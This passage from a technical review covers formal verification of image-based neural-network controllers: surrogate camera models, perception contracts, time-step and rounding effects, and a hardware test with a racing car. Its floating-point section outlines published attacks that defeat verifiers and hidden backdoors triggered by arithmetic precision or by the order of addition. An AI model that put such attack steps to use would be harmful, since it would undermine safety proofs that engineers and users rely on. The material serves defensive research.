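Each object has its own picture and a mask, which gives the fraction α of each pixel that the object covers. The state determines how far the object has moved or turned. For a black pole on a white background, a pixel's brightness is

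α·0 + (1 − α)·1 = 1 − α

Suppose that as the pole turns from 40 to 45 degrees, the fraction of one pixel that it covers rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.6. The pixel's brightness therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the verifier can express it as 0.8 − 0.08·(angle − 40). Other pixels get similar formulas in the same angle, so the verifier can account for one pixel darkening as another brightens. The relation between angle and brightness is generally curved, and an existing tool called DeepG encloses it between two straight lines for each pixel. The method then combines the bounds for all the objects and passes them through the controller and the equations of motion.

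Estornell and colleagues tested this on a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a two-link arm, with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. Bounding the largest images took between 4 and 26 seconds per time step. The resulting sets were useful for several steps but became looser over time, most noticeably for the angle of the arm's second link.

For these scenes, the bounds contain every image the simulator can draw. The proof assumes that the real camera's images match what the drawing rules produce, which is known objects, cut out cleanly, that only move and turn. The experiments leave out changes in brightness, which the method allows in principle, and do not test the assumption on photographs. According to the paper, real scenes would need further guarantees about the gap between simulation and reality.

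### Learned image codes

*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) starts from recorded images instead of states. Its method, SEVIN, trains an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder network that compresses each image into a few numbers (eight in one case) and a decoder network that reconstructs the image from them.

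The method groups the codes by the command that belongs to each image, such as a range of left turns. It draws the smallest convex shape that contains a sample of each group's codes, then enlarges the shape slightly. α,β-CROWN then checks the decoder and controller together to prove that every code in the "left" shape leads to a left turn. The method includes bad viewing conditions by adding images with altered brightness or motion blur and retraining the autoencoder.

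The proof is open-loop. It shows that the controller turns left for a set of images, but not that the car stays in its lane.

The proof also rests on two assumptions about real images. The first is that the controller responds almost identically to an image and to its reconstruction. Parameshwaran and Wang state this assumption explicitly and aim for a difference of about 1% of the command. Engineers can measure the difference on recorded images, but for the proof to hold, it must also be small for unrecorded ones. The second assumption is that the convex shape contains the codes that matter. The shape leaves out codes more than two standard deviations from the group's average, where unusual images are likely to be. It also includes mixtures of codes that may decode to pictures no camera would take. Parameshwaran and Wang used images from the CARLA driving simulator, so they did not test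 either assumption on images of real roads.

### Bounding the error instead of the image

A proof can avoid images if the perception network's only task is to estimate the state. Engineers then assume a limit on the estimate's error, called a perception contract, and prove that the machine is safe for every error within that limit.

The taxiing aircraft shows how this works. Suppose the contract says that the estimated position is within 2 metres of the truth and the estimated heading within 3 degrees. The steering formula turns these into an error of at most

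0.74·2 + 0.44·3 = 2.8 degrees

For small angles and continuous steering, the aircraft's equations of motion are linear. An aircraft that starts on the centreline and parallel to it then strays at most about 3.8 metres, no matter how the errors vary over time. The runway's edge is 10 metres from the centreline, so this contract would be enough. The proof doesn't refer to pixels, and it still holds if engineers replace the perception network with another that meets the contract.

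A contract is also easier to test than a surrogate, because an engineer only has to compare estimates with measured positions. But the contract limits the largest error, and test results are usually given as averages. The 0.38-metre average error that Akinwande and colleagues measured is compatible with an occasional error of 20 metres. Since the contract has to hold for every image, testing can only show how often it fails.

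#### Hamilton–Jacobi analysis

For nonlinear machines, Hamilton–Jacobi analysis can find the starting states from which a contract is enough. It treats the error as an opponent who picks the worst permitted value at every moment. Let m(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the distance to the runway's edge, and let V(x, t) be the smallest margin that the opponent can force within time t. For a short time step s,

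V(x, t + s) = the smaller of m(x) and the lowest V(x′, t)

where x′ ranges over the states the machine can reach in time s under the permitted errors. As s shrinks, this becomes a partial differential equation. The aircraft is safe from every start where V is positive.

The method doesn't enclose the states in boxes, so it avoids the rounding that made the braking proofs fail. But a computer solves the equation on a grid, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as does the number of pieces when a verifier divides the state space. A strict proof would also have to bound the numerical error between grid points. The analysis makes the same assumption about the camera as any other contract does, and solving the equation doesn't test that assumption.

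#### Measured error rates

DeepDECS, a method by Radu Calinescu and colleagues, uses error rates instead of a fixed limit, because a fixed limit poorly describes a network that is usually right but occasionally badly wrong. It is meant for networks that classify images, for example as "obstacle" or "clear". Engineers count how often the network confuses the classes on a test set and build those frequencies into a probabilistic model of the machine. The method then searches for controllers that meet a required probability of safety.

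Suppose the network misses 4% of obstacles and raises a false alarm on 10% of clear images. A robot that moves after one "clear" image drives at 4% of obstacles. If it waits for two in a row, and the errors are independent, this falls to 0.16%, but the robot then hesitates on 19% of clear paths instead of 10%. The search compares such options.

This assumes that the error rates measured on the test set also hold in use, and that an error in one image does not make an error in the next more likely. The test set provides evidence for the rates as long as its images resemble those in use. If its images were taken separately, it provides no evidence that errors in successive images are independent, which is doubtful for a camera. Two images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so glare that hides an obstacle in one will usually hide it in the other. In the worst case, waiting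 for a second image does not reduce the 4% risk at all.

### What would settle the dispute

Most of the surrogate papers compare pixels, which is an indirect test. A proof about the control loop needs only that the controller's command on the real image lies within the range of commands that the surrogate's images produce in the same state. Suppose that, for a car 20 metres from an obstacle, the surrogate's images lead to braking commands between 0.40 and 0.55 of the maximum. If the real image leads to 0.47, the proof covers that moment, however different the images look. The proof doesn't apply to a command of 0.30, even if the images look alike. In the braking problem, that command would give 0.54 m/s² less deceleration than a command of 0.40.

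Engineers could run this test with a camera on a real car and an independent measurement of the car's distance and speed. They could use the same recordings to test the other assumptions, by checking how often a perception contract fails, how much SEVIN's reconstructions change the command, and whether classification errors occur in runs. Images from one drive are too similar to count as independent evidence, so each drive should count as one observation. If 3,000 drives contained no command outside the surrogate's range, engineers could be 95% confident that the chance of one in the next drive, under the same conditions, is below 0.1%.

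Some of the recordings should come from weather and roads that the surrogate's developers have never seen. If the misses occurred mainly in fog, adding a latent variable for fog might fix them. If they were scattered over ordinary drives, a list of physical conditions would not be enough, and a contract with a generous error limit would be more promising.

A further experiment would have to measure how much computing time more realistic conditions add. The colour braking proof has one physical latent variable. Researchers could run Akinwande and colleagues' procedure on a few hundred of the same cells with rain added, then fog, then variation in the obstacle's colour. If each addition raised the computing time by half, ten conditions would take about 58 times as long, which a large company could afford. If each one multiplied it by ten, even three would raise the total from 3,600 GPU-hours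 to 3.6 million.

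## Does the proof hold for the machine that is built?

Besides a camera surrogate, a proof also relies on equations of motion, a rule for when commands take effect, and arithmetic without rounding. If the real machine departs from any of these models, it may reach states that the verifier did not check. Two reasonable models of the same machine can also lead to opposite verdicts.

### One pendulum, three models

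The competition's single pendulum starts between 1.0 and 1.175 radians from upright, moving outwards at up to 0.2 radians per second. Its angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. Sasaki and colleagues report results for two models of this loop, and Akinwande and colleagues add a third.

| Network's command | Pendulum's motion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| New every 0.05 s, held in between | continuous | proved by three tools |
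| Changes continuously | continuous | violated |
| New every 0.05 s | in steps of 0.05 s | violated |

With continuous commands, a pendulum that starts at the greatest angle and speed doesn't get below 1 radian in time. A held command lags slightly behind the motion, so the motor may keep pushing hard after the network would have reduced the push. That could explain why holding the commands helps here.

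The third model uses the forward Euler method, which treats the speed at the start of each step as constant until the next. Suppose the motor gives the pendulum a constant acceleration of −2.3. From the worst start, the exact angle after half a second is

1.175 + 0.2·0.5 − 2.3·0.125 = 0.988

Ten Euler steps replace 0.125 with 0.1125 and give 1.016, so the pendulum meets its deadline in one model and misses it in the other. The real acceleration isn't constant, but an error of this size is enough to change the result.

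Most digital controllers resemble the first model, which Ivanov and colleagues also use for Verisig. That model still assumes that the network computes its command instantly. If the computation takes 0.02 seconds, a car at 30 m/s travels 60 centimetres before the command takes effect. A proof can allow for this delay. The envelope that Prebet and colleagues proved for highway driving covers reaction times and braking forces that vary during the trip. They also found inconsistencies between the written specification of the driving problem and the simulator supplied with it.

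### A time step that puts the goal out of reach

A coarse time step can reverse a verification result, as in TORA, the competition's problem of a cart with a rotating weight. The cart is attached to a spring and moves without friction. Within five seconds, its position x₁ must be between −0.1 and 0.2 while its speed x₂ is between −0.9 and −0.6. All four tools in the 2026 competition proved this for two different controllers, but Akinwande and colleagues report that both controllers fail in their discrete-time version of the problem.

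They base this on random sampling, but the time step of 0.5 seconds given in their appendix is enough to confirm it. One step of the discrete model is

x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + 0.5·x₂(t)

x₂(t+1) = x₂(t) − 0.5·x₁(t) + 0.05·sin(angle of the weight)

Without the last term, every step multiplies x₁² + x₂² by 1.25, whereas for a real cart on a frictionless spring it would stay constant. After ten steps, the discrete cart swings about three times as far as it should. The controller affects the cart only through the last term, which is never larger than 0.05. From any permitted start, the first step takes x₁ below −0.96, which is outside the goal. From the second step on, (x₁, x₂) is always more than 0.97 from zero, while the whole goal lies within 0.93 of zero. No controller could reach the goal in this model, so the failure is not evidence about either network.

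The same arithmetic casts doubt on a result from Akinwande and colleagues, who report that five tools, including CLIPPER, proved the system with the third TORA controller safe. The cart's position must stay between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds, and the appendix gives a time step of one second. With that step, the position falls below −2.3 at the third step from every permitted start, whatever the controller does. The experiments probably used a smaller step than the appendix states, but until this is confirmed, it is unclear which system the five proofs apply to.

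### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Verifiers reason about a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. The result of a sum therefore depends on the order of its terms:

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1

Graphics processors add numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines, or even in two runs on one machine.

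Rounding can also break properties that obviously hold in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), which should never decrease as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x.

#### Attacks on verified networks

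Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how an attacker can use such errors. They attacked image classifiers checked by MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier that Tjeng and colleagues built:

1. Darken an image until the verifier can only just prove that small pixel changes won't alter the network's answer.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change that comes closest to altering it.
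3. Add random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel, without leaving the permitted range, until the running network gives a wrong answer.

They tried this on 64 images with five standard ways of computing the network, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 cases, they found an image that the verifier had ruled out. The Winograd algorithm, which computes image filters faster but less accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82.

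The attack works only on proofs that hold by a tiny margin. CROWN, a verifier with looser bounds, verified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones, so its looseness acted as a safety margin. That protection disappears if the attacker can also design the network. Jia and Rinard built a network for which CROWN's proof was wrong under all five ways of computing it.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) hid backdoors in neural networks that are triggered by how the computer does arithmetic instead of by the input. In one digit classifier, a neuron computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The network switches to wrong answers when the result is 0, so it was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. A second network had a backdoor triggered by the order of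 addition. On a graphics processor running the PyTorch library, it was 98.11% accurate when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% accurate when it processed them singly.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN. All eight caught the easiest of the order-based backdoors but missed the precision backdoor and the hardest order-based one. The hardest one never became active in the eight computing environments they tried, but they argue that a verifier should still find it because nobody can list every order a computer might use.

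#### How much rounding matters for a controller

None of these attacks involved a controller. For a network that outputs a continuous command, ordinary rounding is usually a small disturbance, and a proof can include it. An error of 0.0001 m/s² in a car's acceleration changes its position by about a millimetre after five seconds. The competition's simple car model already allows a disturbance of this size.

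Rounding needs more care when a network picks the highest of several scores. If two advisories from a collision-avoidance network nearly tie, rounding can swap them, so the verifier has to check what happens after each. A backdoor that exploits rounding can change the command by any amount, so a small error margin can't cover it. For controllers, rounding is therefore mainly a security problem that arises when the engineers don't trust the network's supplier.

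#### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to prove the property for a slightly larger set of inputs than necessary. Jia and Rinard reject this as a guarantee, because an unsound verifier's error may be larger than the extra margin.

A verifier can also round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Szász and colleagues prove that the resulting bounds hold for the deployed network if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of additions as that network. The deployed program must therefore always add in a known order. Some libraries enforce this, but according to *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking network computations across different hardware, they reduce speed and require engineering effort.

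Coarser numbers remove the problem. If all weights and neuron values are multiples of 0.01, every product and every sum of products is a multiple of 0.0001. As long as the accumulated error is below 0.00005, rounding to the nearest multiple gives the exact result. Jia and Rinard note that researchers know less about training and verifying such networks robustly.

Engineers could instead verify the program that runs on the machine. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known answers. On average, the tools gave the right verdict on 11%, the wrong one on 3% and no verdict on the rest, so about one verdict in five was wrong. The tools couldn't reliably check more than one layer. Researchers are still working on narrower methods, for instance in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

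### A verified car on a real track

Rounding did not cause any of the crashes in the best-documented hardware test. In *Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car* (2019), Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues trained networks to steer a small car around a right-angled corner in a hallway, using 21 rays from its laser scanner. The car drove at up to 2.4 m/s. They set out to prove that the car, starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre-wide strip, never comes within 30 centimetres of a wall during a seven-second run.

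Ivanov and colleagues trained 12 such controllers, six with each of two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. Verisig proved seven of them safe, ran out of time on four and crashed on one. The researchers then drove all 12 controllers in a real hallway with the same dimensions as the model. Each made ten runs with most reflective surfaces covered and ten with the hallway unaltered, for 240 runs in total.

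The car avoided the walls in 109 of 120 runs with the shiny surfaces covered and in 76 of 120 with them uncovered. The researchers attribute the crashes to the laser scanner. When a shiny surface deflects a ray, the scanner reports no obstacle in that direction, which never happens in the model. Some of these faults occurred even with the covers on.

Splitting the published results by proof and by training algorithm gives a less encouraging picture of what the proofs achieved.

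| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Proved safe (7) | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Not proved safe (5) | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| Trained with DDPG (6) | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| Trained with TD3 (6) | 55 of 60 | 54 of 60 |

When the surfaces were covered, controllers with and without a proof both drove safely in about 90% of runs, although Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlated strongly with safe driving there. In the unchanged hallway, the training algorithm mattered far more than the proof, and one of the proved controllers crashed in all ten runs. The real test was also easier to pass than the specification, because a run counted as safe as long as the car didn't touch a wall.

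How hard a controller was to prove safe may be a better guide to the built machine's performance than the proof itself. For the two proved DDPG controllers, Verisig had to cut the starting strip into pieces 0.2 centimetres wide, and those controllers completed 2 of 20 runs in the unchanged hallway. For the five proved TD3 controllers, pieces 0.5 centimetres wide were enough, and those controllers completed 45 of 50 runs. Sharper reactions make a controller harder to enclose, as results from the navigation robot suggested, and probably make it cope worse with a bad reading. But the sample is small, and the two groups were also trained with different algorithms.

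The proofs are still correct, because they covered a scanner that always reports the distance to the nearest wall. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five rays near the corner. The DDPG controller that had crashed in every run then stayed safe in 24% of simulated runs, and two TD3 controllers stayed safe in 75% and 83%. If the model had included such faults, a sound verifier would have rejected all three controllers. It would also have had many more cases to check, because there are 20,349 ways for five of the 21 rays to fail at each control step. The researchers could not train a controller that withstood the faults.

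More recent tests of both proved and unproved controllers on real vehicles seem to be rare. Most of the 2025 and 2026 results in earlier sections come from simulation. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) tried to verify controllers that keep a drone modelled on a gliding seed close to a planned path. Their training methods improved performance and robustness, but the drone's complex motion and the limits of the tools, including CORA, limited what they could prove.

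### What aviation regulators accept

Under conventional aviation standards, developers trace each line of code back to a requirement. This doesn't work for a trained network, whose behaviour comes from its weights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore developed learning assurance, which requires evidence about the data, the training process and the finished model. EASA refined the idea in two joint projects with Daedalean, a company that develops machine learning for aircraft.

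Formal proof is one way to produce evidence in this scheme. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* presents a joint study with the avionics maker Collins Aerospace on using formal methods within learning assurance. Collins Aerospace (2023) describes formal methods as "anticipated means of compliance" for a set of key certification objectives, so a developer could meet those objectives with a proof or in other ways. The study's practical example was a network that estimates a component's remaining useful life. This network controls nothing, so a proof about it needs no plant model and avoids most of the difficulties in this section.

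A later EASA project compared methods for approving machine learning. EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome* cites the Collins study for identifying formal methods as an efficient way to meet certification objectives, and lists drone collision avoidance among the test cases. The project mainly examined whether the data is representative, whether the model generalises to new inputs, and whether it is robust. A proof about a network can help with robustness, but it cannot show that the training data resembles real flights. EASA plans to use the project's findings in its rulemaking on AI.

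The industry standard for this area, called ARP6983 by SAE International and ED-324 by EUROCAE, comes from a joint committee the two bodies set up in 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft until mid-September 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. The standard governs the process by which developers build and check a system. A proof would presumably be one piece of evidence among several.

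The standard may be a poor fit for many of the controllers in this field. EUROCAE lists a separate analysis of reinforcement learning and the gaps in how ED-324 covers it. That analysis is still in draft and is due in June 2027. Until it is finished, developers who train controllers by reinforcement learning will have less guidance than those who train on a fixed set of labelled data.

### Tracing each crash to an assumption

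The racing car experiment couldn't show whether proofs make machines safer, because the proofs didn't allow for the faults that caused the crashes. In a better experiment, engineers would state every assumption in the proof as a number. For example, the proof could allow distance readings to be off by up to 5 centimetres, the acceleration to differ from the model by up to 0.2 m/s², commands to arrive up to 0.02 seconds late, and rounding to change commands by up to 0.0001. The engineers would then record all four quantities while the car drives, using an independent measurement of its position.

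If every recorded step stays within the allowances, the proof covers the run, and a crash would mean that the proof or the verifier is wrong. If a step exceeds an allowance before the crash, engineers can identify which one from the record, then widen it or fix the hardware. Even a single crash would be informative, because this reasoning doesn't depend on how often each situation occurs.

Testing whether proved controllers crash less often would take many more runs than the 70 and 50 per hallway in the racing car results. If unproved controllers crashed in 10% of runs and proved ones in 5%, engineers would need about 435 runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Both groups should also use the same training algorithm, since the choice of algorithm had the largest effect in the unchanged hallway.

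The allowances would have to be wide enough for real hardware, which makes the proof harder. If the car needs an allowance for five missing rays and a verifier still proves some controllers safe, careful measurement can close the gap between model and machine. If every controller crashes under that allowance, a better verifier won't help, and the car needs a second sensor or a controller trained differently.
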